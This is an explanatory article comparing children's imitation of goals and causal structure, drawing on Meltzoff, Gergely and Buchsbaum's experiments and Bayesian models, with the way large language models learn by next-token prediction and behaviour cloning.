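# Do large language models imitate goals and causes, as children do, or only surface patterns?

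## What does it mean to imitate a goal rather than a behaviour?

Imitation is learning to do something by watching someone else do it. Children pick up much of their culture this way, and psychologists have studied for decades what children take from the people they copy. Computer scientists also use the word for machines that learn from records of what people did. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, imitate in this sense because they learn to write from a huge amount of human writing. How much they have in common with children depends largely on whether each copies what someone did or what that person was trying to do.

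An experiment in Meltzoff (1995), *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, illustrates the difference between imitating a goal and imitating a behaviour. While an 18-month-old child watched, an adult held a wooden toy shaped like a dumbbell by its two ends and tried to pull it apart, but one hand slipped off and the toy stayed whole. After two more failed attempts, the adult put the toy in front of the child. Most of the children pulled it apart, although they had never seen it come apart and could easily have copied the hand slipping off.

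A watcher could copy several things from a demonstration like this. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, list the demonstrator's actions, their results and the goal behind them, and define the field's usual terms as combinations of the three.

| Term | What the copier takes | What a child would do after seeing the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Mimicry | The movements | Pull, and let one hand slide off |
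| Emulation | The result, by any means | Nothing in particular, since the toy never changed |
| Goal emulation | What the demonstrator was trying to bring about | Get the toy apart somehow, perhaps with one end under a knee |
| Imitative learning | The movements together with the goal and its result | Grip the ends and pull as the adult did, until the toy comes apart |

The emulation row shows why a failed attempt is useful to an experimenter. A child who sees an adult separate a toy into two pieces can copy that result without knowing what the adult wanted, because the result and the goal are the same, but a failed attempt leaves no result to copy.

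Overimitation, the copying of actions that the result does not need, can fit more than one category in the table. If the adult had tapped the toy on the tabletop before pulling, a child who tapped it too would be overimitating, because the tapping does nothing. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* recounts that Horner and Whiten first observed this in 3- and 4-year-olds retrieving a reward from a transparent puzzle box. Researchers usually measure whether children keep the useless actions. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* says they pay little attention to whether children reproduce the form of each movement or only its effect on the object.

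The definitions of imitation and emulation are not quite settled. Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, find two definitions of imitation in use. The broad one covers copying any observed behaviour, and the narrow one covers only copying someone's means in order to reach a specific goal. The broad definition suits a comparison with machines better, because under the narrow one a system that ignores goals fails to imitate by definition. *The direct perception hypothesis* reports that researchers also disagree over whether emulation requires any understanding of goals, and that some therefore use the term "result emulation" for the kind that need not. Result emulation was enough to account for most of what the birds did in *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos*.

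### What counts as a goal, and as a cause

A goal representation is an internal state that stands for the outcome an agent is pursuing, separate from the movements or words used to reach it. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) say that such states steer behaviour towards whatever would achieve the outcome, and that they combine with the rest of what the agent knows. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps starts to stretch. Abel and Ho do not offer these two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, but experimenters can test for the second. They train a rat to run through a maze to water, then move the water. A rat running on habit keeps going to the old spot, so if the rat stops going there with minimal training, researchers take that as evidence of a goal representation.

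Abel and Ho also give an example of why averaging old behaviours is no substitute for having a goal. A rat has one good route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may go straight to the big cheese and miss both small pieces. A rat that wanted all three pieces would take a different route.

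Meltzoff distinguished the goal of an act from an intention, by which he meant a state in the actor's mind that causes the act, and he held that his experiment could not show which of the two the children had understood. A language model might likewise represent what a person is trying to do without representing anything about that person's mind or pursuing a goal itself. Failure at a task does not prove that a model lacks the relevant representation, because, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, the same representation can lead to robust success in one algorithm and robust failure in another.

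Causal structure means which actions or objects produce an effect, and how the effect would change if one of them changed. Meltzoff's toy came apart under a strong pull, while banging or shaking it did nothing. A child who knows this can keep the pull, drop the rest and try another grip if the first one fails. A child who knows the goal knows what has to happen, but needs some grasp of causes to know which parts of the demonstration made it happen. The direct way to learn which parts matter is to intervene, which means changing something oneself and seeing what follows.

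### Why the two kinds of copier look alike

Nobody can see a goal or a cause, so a watcher has to infer them. The standard account of how to do that is Bayes' rule. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis made that evidence. In symbols, for a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

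Here *P(h)* is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and *P(d | h)* is the likelihood. The sum covers all the hypotheses being considered and makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the child watching the adult with the dumbbell starts out thinking there is a 0.3 probability that the adult wants to pull the toy apart and a 0.7 probability that the adult is merely handling it. A pull that ends in a slip has a probability of 0.2 if the adult wants the toy apart and 0.02 if the adult is merely handling it. After one slip, the probability that the adult wants the toy apart rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.014), or about 0.81. After a second slip, it is about 0.98. Researchers call this kind of reasoning inverse planning when the likelihoods, here 0.2 and 0.02, are based on which actions would be sensible for someone who had the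 goal.

The same rule applies to the experimenter, who is trying to infer whether the child copies movements or goals. Suppose the adult succeeds in pulling the toy apart. A child who copies movements will grip and pull, and so will a child who wants the toy in two pieces. The observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihoods cancel and the experimenter learns nothing, however many times the trial is repeated. The experimenter needs a situation in which the two children would act differently, such as when the adult's hand slips, or when the child's own toy has a screw thread and needs a twist.

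Testing an imitator in a new situation may still not show whether it has copied a goal or only surface patterns, meaning regularities in the observable words or movements. An imitator that copies only surface patterns might have learned so many that one happens to fit the new situation.

### The question raised in 2023

The developmental psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, applied this distinction to AI. They described large language models, and related models that handle images, as "efficient and powerful imitation engines", and saw them as cultural technologies comparable to writing and print. By imitation they meant generalising within existing knowledge and skill, and by innovation, going beyond it.

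They then described how imitation by models might differ from imitation by children. Model imitation "can be viewed as the abstract mapping of one pattern to another", while human imitation, from early in life, "appears to be mediated by goal representation and the understanding of causal structure". They wrote that it would be interesting to find out "whether large models also replicate these features of human imitation".

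Yiu and colleagues hedged both halves of the contrast and phrased the last part as a question. They also acknowledged that developmental psychologists debate how much of children's copying serves understanding, with overimitation as the difficult case. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, an earlier version of the paper, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) wrote that these systems, "like children, are skilled imitators". The published version says only that the systems "allow skilled imitation", which fits the authors' view that people should not think of them as agents.

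The paper's experiments did not directly test whether models imitate goals. They tested whether participants could choose an unusual object to do a missing tool's job and work out how an unfamiliar machine operates. One part of the tool study was labelled "imitation", but participants in that part chose which object went best with a familiar tool, such as a compass, and had no demonstrator to copy. Citing the paper as evidence that models copy without goals therefore goes further than the paper does. Some of the models also named the research group's own earlier articles as the source of their answers, so they may have been repeating patterns from those articles.

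### How a language model imitates

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its error, or loss, on a text of *T* tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

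where *a*ₜ is the token that actually stands at position *t* and *θ* stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a text runs "she pulled the toy apart" and the model gave "apart" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training shifts the weights to bring the total down across a vast number of texts. This amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain: the procedure looks for the model under which the training text would have been most probable.

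The formula has no term for the writer's purpose or for cause and effect. A model could still represent both, because people write a great deal about pursuing goals, and the next word often depends on what somebody wants.

In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, on human judgements of its outputs, or on whether its outputs succeed, for instance whether a program it wrote passes its tests. Yiu and colleagues (2023) thought that training on human judgements might count as another form of cultural transmission, but complained that little was known about what feedback the models received. Training on success complicates the comparison with children, because it rewards the result, whatever words led to it, which is closer to emulation than to mimicry. It still does not guarantee that the model represents a goal, since reward can also build habits, such as when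 a rat keeps running to where the water used to be.

A language model imitates in two senses. During training it learns from the whole corpus, written by millions of people with no common purpose. Afterwards it can also follow examples that a user puts in a prompt, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model will typically continue with "maison". This second sense is closer to what the child did after watching one adult for about twenty seconds. If the user misspells one of the French words, the mistake is similar to the slipping hand, because the model can either misspell its answer too or write what the user evidently meant. Correct spelling alone would be weak evidence that the model had inferred the user's goal, though, because correct spellings are far more common in its training data and it could just be reproducing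 them.

Behaviour cloning, a method roboticists have long used, is much like the first kind. It trains a system to output the action that a demonstrator took in each observed situation. *ACT-JEPA* (2025), a paper on robot learning, describes it as supervised learning from pairs of states and actions. Next-token prediction is a special case, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. Yiu and colleagues compare behaviour cloning to a novice who copies how somebody uses a tool without fully understanding why the tool works.

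Small errors in a cloned system can compound. A cloned driver drifts a little, reaches a position on the road where the human drivers in its data never were, and has no example to copy. A driver that represented the goal of staying in the lane, and knew what the steering wheel does, could steer back. The same drift in a long machine-written text could come from copying without goals, but Rohatgi and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation, which is that the family of models under training may not include the demonstrator's true behaviour. If the family does include it, their guarantee on quality does not weaken as the sequence gets longer. If it does not, the error (a squared distance between the model's distribution and the demonstrator's) can grow in proportion to length, even when the family contains a much closer match than the trained model.

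## Do children copy the goal or the movement?

The slipping hand experiment is one of several in which a child can copy the demonstrator's goal or the demonstrator's movements, but not both. Psychologists have separated the two by making the adult fail, having the adult announce an accident, removing the object the adult was aiming for, or occupying the adult's hands. Most of the children were between 12 and 18 months old and could not explain what they had understood, so the evidence is mostly what they did in the minute or less after the adult handed over the toy.

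### Failed attempts and accidents

Meltzoff tested forty 18-month-olds in four groups of ten. Every child got five toys, one at a time: the dumbbell, a box with a recessed button and a stick to press it, a loop to hang on a prong, a string of beads to drop into a cylinder, and a plastic square with a hole to fit over a post. Depending on the group, the adult succeeded three times with each toy, failed three times, handled the toy without attempting the act, or gave no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with the toy.

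| What the children saw | Target acts in 50 trials | Average per child, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 38 | 3.8 |
| Three failures | 40 | 4.0 |
| Handling only | 10 | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 12 | 1.2 |

Children who had seen only failed attempts did as well as children who had seen successes. They took about a second longer on average, which could easily be chance, and on the videotapes Meltzoff did not see them finding the answer by trial and error.

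Meltzoff thought it unlikely that the children were copying the misses and succeeding by accident, because missing the post with the square is easier than fitting it on, and because children whose own hands slipped off the dumbbell immediately pulled harder. Children of this age can also copy pointless movements when that is all they see. In the handling group, nine of ten reproduced at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards, while only two of the other thirty children made any such movement. The misses also didn't form a pattern that a child could continue, since the stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high.

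Children might also complete the act because a failed attempt brings the right parts of a toy close together. A child who notices the loop beside the prong, for example, might hang it there without thinking about what the adult wanted. The handling group provides some evidence against this, because those children saw the stick pass over the button and the loop slide past the prong but seldom did the target act. However, the handling did not exactly match the failed attempts. The adult who only handled the beads dropped them 10 centimetres from the cylinder, whereas in one of the failed attempts the beads touched its rim.

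In a second experiment, Meltzoff showed thirty 18-month-olds a woman failing to pull the dumbbell apart, and thirty others a mechanical device whose pincers gripped, pulled and slipped off in much the same way. Of the children who watched the woman, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Both groups had looked at the demonstration almost the whole time. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers attribute goals to people but not to objects.

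That conclusion is somewhat too strong. No group watched the machine succeed, so the children may not have treated a machine as something to learn from. Infants can also identify the goals of some demonstrators that are not people. The review *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* lists studies in which infants from 6.5 months identified the goals of a humanoid robot, though 12-month-olds expected an object to appear where a person looked and not where a robot looked. Pincers on a box have no eyes and hardly any body, so they may have lacked the features infants use to recognise an agent.

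Other researchers have repeated the main result, once with 18-month-olds and once with 15-month-olds, according to *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006). The first of these replications also included 12-month-olds, who did not complete the failed acts. Schwier and colleagues caution against concluding that 12-month-olds do not understand goals at all, because the task also requires a child to imagine a result that nobody has produced and then bring it about.

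Accidental actions offer a test without that extra step. In *Fourteen- through 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello, 1998), an adult performed pairs of actions on toys that then did something interesting, saying "There!" with some actions and "Woops!" with others. When twenty infants had a turn to make the toy work, they copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones. Infants who copied whatever they saw would have had no reason to prefer the intended ones. However, the infants may have relied on the adult's voice alone. A child who has learned that "Woops!" goes with spilled milk can leave an action out without considering what the adult meant to do.

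### The right ear with the wrong hand

Older children copying a simple gesture sometimes reach for the right place with the wrong hand. In experiments that Bekkering, Wohlschläger and Gattis published in 2000, an adult touched one ear and children, who were 4 years old on average, had to do the same. Sometimes the adult used the hand on the same side as the ear, and sometimes reached across the body. The children usually touched the correct ear, but when the adult reached across, they often used the nearer hand.

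An older explanation of such errors is that a young child's nervous system is too immature for movements across the middle of the body. The experiments count against this, because the same children made fewer errors when the adult crossed both arms at once. Errors also fell when the adult always touched the same ear, so the children didn't have to choose between ears. In another experiment, the adult touched dots on a table, and the children covered the correct dot but often used the wrong hand. When the adult touched the table without dots, the children were much better at using the correct hand.

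Bekkering and colleagues proposed that a watcher breaks an action down into goals, and that the main goal then triggers the movement the watcher most often uses to reach it. They thought this works the same way in children, adults and animals, and that differences in accuracy come from working memory. In this theory, a goal can be as simple as an ear or a dot, and the child does not need to know anything about the adult's mind.

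Sceptics replied that dots and ears are also easy to notice. They used a version of the task for adults, in which people copy someone who puts a pen into one of two coloured cups. People usually choose the wrong hand more often than the wrong cup, as the goal theory predicts. When the experimenters moved the colours from the cups to the hands, which changed what stood out but not the purpose of the action, people became more accurate about the hand than about the cup.

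Carpenter, Call and Tomasello found the same kind of switch in much younger children. In their study, *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (2005), an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. For some infants the mouse ended up in a little house, and for others it stopped at the same place but there was no house. When there was a house, infants of both ages usually put the mouse straight into it and left out the hopping and the noises. When there was no house, they copied both. Carpenter and colleagues took this to mean that infants treat the hopping as a way of getting to the house if there is one, and as the goal itself if there is not.

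*The role of context in “overimitation”* describes a similar result from Wakefield and colleagues, who asked slightly older children, aged 4 to 9, what a demonstrator was doing. The children were more likely to name the movement itself as the goal when no objects were present. Wakefield and colleagues did not test whether those children also copied the movement more faithfully.

The mouse experiment has the same weakness as the dot experiment. The house gives the action an end point, but it is also attractive to look at and play with, which could distract the infant from the hopping. To separate these two effects, an experimenter would need an equally attractive house that plainly has nothing to do with where the mouse is going.

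### The light switched on with the forehead

In the most contested experiment of this kind, published by Meltzoff in 1988, infants seemed simply to copy a movement. The 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and light up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király argue in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* that infants copy a new means only if it seems the most rational one available. In their explanation, the infants in Meltzoff's study had noticed that the adult's hands were free and concluded that using the head must have some advantage.

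To test this, the researchers had some infants watch a demonstrator who pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. Only 21% of these infants (3 of 14) later touched the light with their heads, against 69% (9 of 13) of those who saw a demonstrator with her hands free. All the infants in both groups also touched the light with a hand, so those who used their heads did so in addition to the easy method.

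Inverse planning puts the reasoning that Gergely and colleagues had in mind into numbers. For the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, use

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_g(b,a')}}$$

Here *a* is an action, *g* is a goal and *b* is the planner's beliefs about its surroundings. *Q* is the estimated cost of reaching the goal by a plan that begins with that action, and *β* sets how reliably the planner picks the action with the lowest *Q*. A planner with a high *β* almost always picks that action, and one with a *β* near zero acts almost at random.

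Suppose, using invented numbers, that *β* is 1 and that lighting the box with the head takes 2.2 units more effort than using a hand. The formula then implies that a demonstrator who only wants the light on will use her head about one time in ten. If her hands are holding a blanket, she can't use them, so she will use her head every time. A demonstrator for whom using the head matters, perhaps because the box works better that way, will use it every time, whether or not her hands are free.

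Suppose also that the infant starts with a probability of 0.2 that using the head matters. After seeing a head touch from someone whose hands are free, the probability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.2}{0.28} \approx 0.71$$

If the demonstrator's hands are occupied, it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 1} = 0.2$$

The infant learns nothing in the second case, because both kinds of demonstrator would have used their foreheads. The results of 0.71 and 0.2 are close to the experiment's 69% and 21%, but this is not evidence for the theory, because the inputs were invented and different ones would have given different results.

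There is better evidence that adults reason in roughly this way, though it doesn't show that 14-month-olds can. Ying and colleagues had 222 adults play a treasure hunt in which they could search for a hidden amulet themselves or, for a smaller penalty, watch another player who knew where it was. The other player might be after a different treasure, so it helped to work out where that player was heading. One model used inverse planning and weighed the penalty for watching against the penalty for searching. Its predictions of how long people would watch had a correlation of 0.83 with how long they did. On average, people needed 38 steps to finish a game and this model needed 37, while two models that did not infer the other player's goal needed 44 and 46.

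### How much of the adult's mind the infant needs

Infants could work out why the demonstrator used the forehead from the light, the head and the blanket, all of which they can see, without considering what the demonstrator was thinking. Gergely's own explanation, which he calls the teleological stance, includes this idea. On this view, one-year-olds connect an action, an end state and the constraints of the situation by assuming that actions bring about end states efficiently, without attributing a desire or a belief to anyone.

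Schwier and colleagues give such findings a richer interpretation, as a sign that infants understand other people's intentions as choices among plans. In their experiment, thirty-two 12-month-olds watched a toy dog enter a cardboard house by jumping down the chimney. During the demonstration, the front door was locked for half the infants, so the dog had no other way in, and open for the rest. The door was always open when the infants took their turn. Of the infants who had seen the dog use the chimney when the door was open, 81% used the chimney at least once in two trials, compared with 44% of those who had seen the door locked.

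The dog did exactly the same things in both versions, and nobody wore a blanket, so the experiment complements the forehead study. But it has weaknesses of its own. The groups did not differ reliably on the first trial, and nearly all of the effect came from the second. The infants in the locked-door group also saw a closed door become an open one just before their turn, which may have drawn them towards the door.

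Neither experiment can distinguish Gergely's reading from the richer one. The difference would show if the demonstrator were mistaken, for instance if she used her head because she wrongly believed her hands were stuck. Her choice should seem odd to an infant who considers only the visible situation, in which her hands are free, but sensible to one who considers her beliefs, the *b* in the formula.

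*The direct perception hypothesis* proposes a simpler explanation than either: people mostly see what others are trying to do rather than infer it from their movements. Seeing an action's meaning makes its physical details harder to notice, just as seeing the vase in the vase-and-faces picture makes it harder to see the faces. On this view, when someone in the forehead study is holding a blanket, using their head to turn on a light makes immediate sense, so the infant sees a person turning on a light and overlooks the head. When the person's hands are free, using the head makes no sense, so the infant notices the movement and copies it.

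### Distraction and posture

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) noticed that the blanket, besides occupying the demonstrator's hands, covered her whole upper body and made her look strange. This could have drawn the infants' attention away from what she did with her head. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* repeated both of the original conditions and added two more. In one, the demonstrator wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up game, so that the infants had time to get used to the sight. Because her hands were busy, she kicked a ball to them. In the other, her hands were free, but she put two boxes with red smiley faces on the table.

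The rival explanations lead to different expectations for the new conditions:

| Demonstration | If infants judge her choice | If the scene distracts them | Infants who used their heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | Copy | Copy | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding an unfamiliar blanket | Don't copy | Don't copy | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding a familiar blanket | Don't copy | Copy | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | Copy | Copy less | 8 of 15 |

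The first two rows show that the original finding replicated. Across the two laboratories, 19 of 27 infants used their heads after seeing free hands, compared with 7 of 28 after seeing the blanket for the first time. The effect in the original conditions therefore looks real, but researchers disagree about what causes it.

The result from the familiar-blanket condition counts most strongly against the rational explanation. Those infants had spent longer than any others with a person who could not use her hands, yet they copied her head touch as often as infants who saw a person with free hands. The smiley-face condition provides weaker evidence, because its result did not differ reliably from either of the original conditions. Beisert and colleagues found a significant trend only when they ranked it between those two. They nevertheless rejected the idea that judging the rationality of an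 action plays a key role in what 14-month-olds copy.

A year earlier, Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering, who had also worked on the forehead study, had offered another explanation. When infants bend to touch a lamp with their heads, they put their hands on the table to keep their balance. The demonstrator with free hands also had hers on the table, but the one in the blanket did not. According to this explanation, seeing a posture that matches their own triggers the movement in the infants' motor system, so they copy less when the demonstrator's posture is different.

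Beisert and colleagues report that Paulus and his co-authors tested the idea by changing the demonstrator's posture. Few infants copied the head touch when she held her empty hands in the air, or when a button kept the blanket closed so she didn't need to hold it. Many copied it when she had a ball in each hand. One would expect roughly the reverse if infants considered whether the adult could have used her hands. Beisert and colleagues think distraction explains these results too, because raised hands and a buttoned blanket look odd, whereas the infants had already seen her play with the balls. They add that posture cannot explain their own familiar-blanket condition, where the infants copied the head touch without any match in posture.

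People tend to copy movements they see, even when those movements are of no use to them. In *Moving higher and higher*, Forbes and Hamilton (2017) had 27 young adults watch a video of someone pointing to a series of targets, then point to the same targets themselves. Participants raised their hands higher when the person in the video had done so, even when her movement was so exaggerated that other people rated it as irrational. They also moved higher after watching her avoid an obstacle, although there was nothing in their own way. In an earlier experiment of this type, the difference was only about 3 millimetres. This effect is very different from choosing to light a lamp with one's forehead, but it shows that someone can deliberately copy a goal while unintentionally copying part of the movement.

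### The replies

A defender of rational imitation could say that the familiar blanket changed what the infants believed. After five minutes, they may have decided that the woman was no longer cold and could have let go. In the invented calculation, the probability that the head matters is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, if someone who only wanted the light on would use her head half the time. To return it to 0.71, the infants would have to think her hands were effectively free. This reply is possible, but a similar one could be made for almost any result, so it is weak without a separate measure of what infants think about blankets.

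Gergely and Csibra made a more substantial addition to the theory. They proposed, as Forbes and Hamilton describe, that infants are especially ready to copy when an adult signals that a demonstration is for the infant's benefit. This would explain why infants copy an inefficient head touch even when they can see that a hand works. In later experiments from the same group, 14-month-olds copied this kind of odd action only when the adult had communicated with them during the demonstration. However, Beisert's demonstrator called the infant by name and said "Look what I am doing!" in all four conditions, so teaching signals alone cannot explain the differences between those conditions.

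The forehead experiments compared separate groups of infants, so they don't show whether an individual child would change what it copies when the demonstrator's situation changes. Buttelmann (2017) set out to test this with 14-month-olds, and describes infants of this age as adapting what they copy rather than reenacting everything they see. Testing the same infants in both situations removes chance differences between small groups. It removes the distraction problem only if the free and constrained demonstrations are equally eye-catching.

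The result with the familiar blanket is also hard to explain on the direct perception account. Using one's head while holding a blanket makes as much sense after five minutes as at the start, so infants should still have overlooked the head. To explain the result, infants would have had to find the action harder to understand as they got used to the scene, but one would expect the opposite.

### The experiments that do not need the forehead result

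The findings on failed attempts, accidents, the ears and the mouse come from separate tasks, so they would not change even if the blanket worked purely by distraction. A similar explanation could still apply to the ears and the mouse, because in both cases the goal was also something to look at. Even so, children in those experiments sometimes copied the end point and sometimes the movement, which would be hard to explain if they could copy only one of them. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) describes a view in which children rank the goals they see in an action. If the result ranks highest, they achieve it by any suitable means, and if the way of doing it ranks highest, they copy that too, which could be one reason for overimitation.

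The results with failed attempts are the hardest to explain away. The children had never seen the toys produce the effects they went on to produce, so their choice of actions is hard to explain by effects they already knew. The demonstrator's posture didn't reveal the missing result either, because the hands started in the same position whether they slipped off the dumbbell or pulled it apart.

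## How do children work out which actions matter?

A child who knows what an adult wanted still has to decide which of the adult's actions to copy. Someone making a peanut butter sandwich might wipe their hands on a paper towel and then twist the lid off the jar. A child who sees this once could easily think the wiping is part of the recipe. After a few sandwiches, the child may notice that the person always twists the lid but only sometimes wipes their hands. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) uses this example to introduce an experiment on whether preschoolers use such differences. Most earlier studies had shown children a sequence only once, with objects they already had beliefs about, and the strength of those beliefs was unknown. Buchsbaum and colleagues used unfamiliar toys and several demonstrations so they could calculate what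 the evidence supported.

### Three actions and a musical toy

The 81 children in the first experiment were 3 to 5 years old, with an average age of four and a half. The experimenter brought out a toy, either a ball with rubbery bumps or a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. She said she knew it played music but not how to make it go, and suggested trying some things. She performed five sequences of three actions, such as rolling the toy, shaking it and knocking on it. She did each sequence twice, and acted pleased if music played and disappointed if it didn't. Then the child had a turn.

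Each of the three groups of 27 children saw a different pattern of evidence. In the table, each letter stands for one action, so ABC might be knock, stretch, roll.

| Group | Sequences followed by music | Sequences followed by silence | Copied a whole successful sequence | Did only B and C | Did only C | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC (three of the five) | DEC, EDC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
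| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| C | ABC, DBC, EBC, ADC, AEC | None | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

In the ABC group, 74% of the children copied all three actions, compared with 37% in the BC group and 30% in the C group. About a quarter of the BC group did only B and C, although they had never seen those two actions without another action first.

The BC and C groups saw exactly the same movements, and only the music differed. In the BC group, seven children did only B and C, and none did only C. In the C group, eight did only C, and none did only B and C. Children who paid attention only to the movements would have had no reason to differ. The children also couldn't have learned which actions mattered by experimenting. The researchers switched the music on by remote control as soon as a child did C, whatever came before it, and they analysed only what the child had done up to then.

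Almost a third of all the children did something else. Some invented new combinations, such as BEC, and others made mistakes, such as copying a sequence that had just failed. This tended to happen more in the BC and C groups, and Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest that children explore more when it is less clear what makes the toy work.

### Ruling explanations out

The researchers compared the children's choices with a model based on Bayes' rule. Each hypothesis in the model is a list of the sequences that make the toy play. The list can include any demonstrated sequence, such as ABC, or the end of one, such as BC or C. The model assumes that a sequence that works always works, so the likelihood of each demonstration is 1 if the hypothesis predicts what happened and 0 if it doesn't, and a single wrong prediction rules the hypothesis out.

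The demonstrations for the BC group show how this works.

| Demonstration | Result | Is C enough? | Are B and C enough? | Does it take all three actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Music | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if ABC works |
| ADC | Silence | No, because C had no effect | Possibly | Possibly |
| DBC | Music | No | Possibly | Only if DBC works as well |
| AEC | Silence | No | Possibly | No change |
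| EBC | Music | No | Possibly | Only if EBC works too |

Two main explanations remain. Either B and C are enough and the first action makes no difference, or the toy responds to three separate sequences, ABC, DBC and EBC, but not to BC alone. Each success has made the second explanation more complicated, but none has ruled it out. The experimenter never did B and C alone, which would have shown which explanation was right.

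The choice between them therefore depends on the prior. The model gives each candidate sequence *a* a prior probability of being on the list:

$$p_a = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, e^{-b(|a|-2)}}$$

Here |*a*| is the number of actions in the sequence. A low *π* means the learner expects few sequences to work, and a positive *b* means the learner expects longer sequences to be more likely to work. The values *π* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.4 best matched the children. They give a three-action sequence a prior probability of about 0.31, a two-action sequence 0.10 and a single action 0.03.

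The prior for a whole hypothesis is the probability that each sequence it includes works, multiplied by the probability that each of the others doesn't. For "only BC works", that is 0.10 × 0.69³, or about 0.033. For "ABC, DBC and EBC work but BC doesn't", it is 0.31³ × 0.90, or about 0.027. Both priors also contain the same factors for the sequences already ruled out, but these cancel. Scaled to sum to 1, the probabilities are about 0.55 for the first explanation and 0.45 for the second.

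The full model also allows for mixed hypotheses, in which BC works and some of the longer sequences are also causes. It assumes that a learner picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability, then performs at random one of the sequences that the hypothesis treats as causes. With those additions, the learner does BC alone about 49% of the time and a full sequence about 51% of the time. Of the 17 children in the BC group who did one or the other, seven did BC alone.

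These numbers depend heavily on the preference for longer sequences. If *b* were zero, "only BC works" would be 81 times as probable as the three-sequence explanation, and the learner in the full model would perform a full sequence only about 15% of the time. In the ABC group, A came before B and C every time the music played, so ABC and BC fit the demonstrations equally well. ABC is four times as probable only because it is longer.

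Buchsbaum and colleagues think that children may prefer longer sequences because they believe adults are rational and seldom do anything unnecessary. The fitted number doesn't establish this, because it measures only how strong the preference is, and a habit of copying whatever an adult does could produce the same preference.

### When the demonstrator is a teacher

In a second experiment, 27 children, again about four years old, saw the same demonstrations as the BC group, but from an experimenter who seemed to know the toy. She said it was hers and that she would show the child some things that made it play music and some that didn't. This time no child did B and C alone. Fourteen copied a full sequence, and 13 did something else.

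The model can explain this with one more term, the probability that the demonstrator would choose the actions *a* if hypothesis *h* were true:

$$P(h \mid a, e) \propto P(e \mid h, a)\, P(a \mid h)\, P(h)$$

Here *e* is the effect. Someone who is trying things at random is equally likely to choose *a* whichever hypothesis is true, so the new term cancels. A helpful teacher is more likely to choose actions that would lead a learner to the truth:

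$$P_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid a, e)$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a demonstrator does just two actions on a box, A and then B, and a sticker comes out. At first, the child thinks it equally likely that the box needs both actions or only B. If the demonstrator is acting at random, the child should still think so afterwards.

Now suppose that the demonstrator is a teacher who shows only sequences that work. If the box needs both actions, she has to do both. If B is enough, she could do B alone, which would leave the learner certain of this, or do both, which would leave the learner giving it a probability of 0.5. If she chooses each option in proportion to the probability the learner would then give to the truth, she does both only a third of the time. A child who sees her do both should therefore give a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75, that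 the box needs both. This reasoning is a form of inverse planning in which the demonstrator's goal is to inform the child. If the demonstrator instead just wants a sticker and is equally happy with any method that works, the probability is 0.67.

This makes the extra copying reasonable, since a good teacher would leave out a pointless step. But the experiment is less conclusive than the mathematics. The experimenter who didn't know the toy also invited the child to help work it out, which may itself have encouraged children to try something shorter. In addition, the comparison group came from the earlier experiment.

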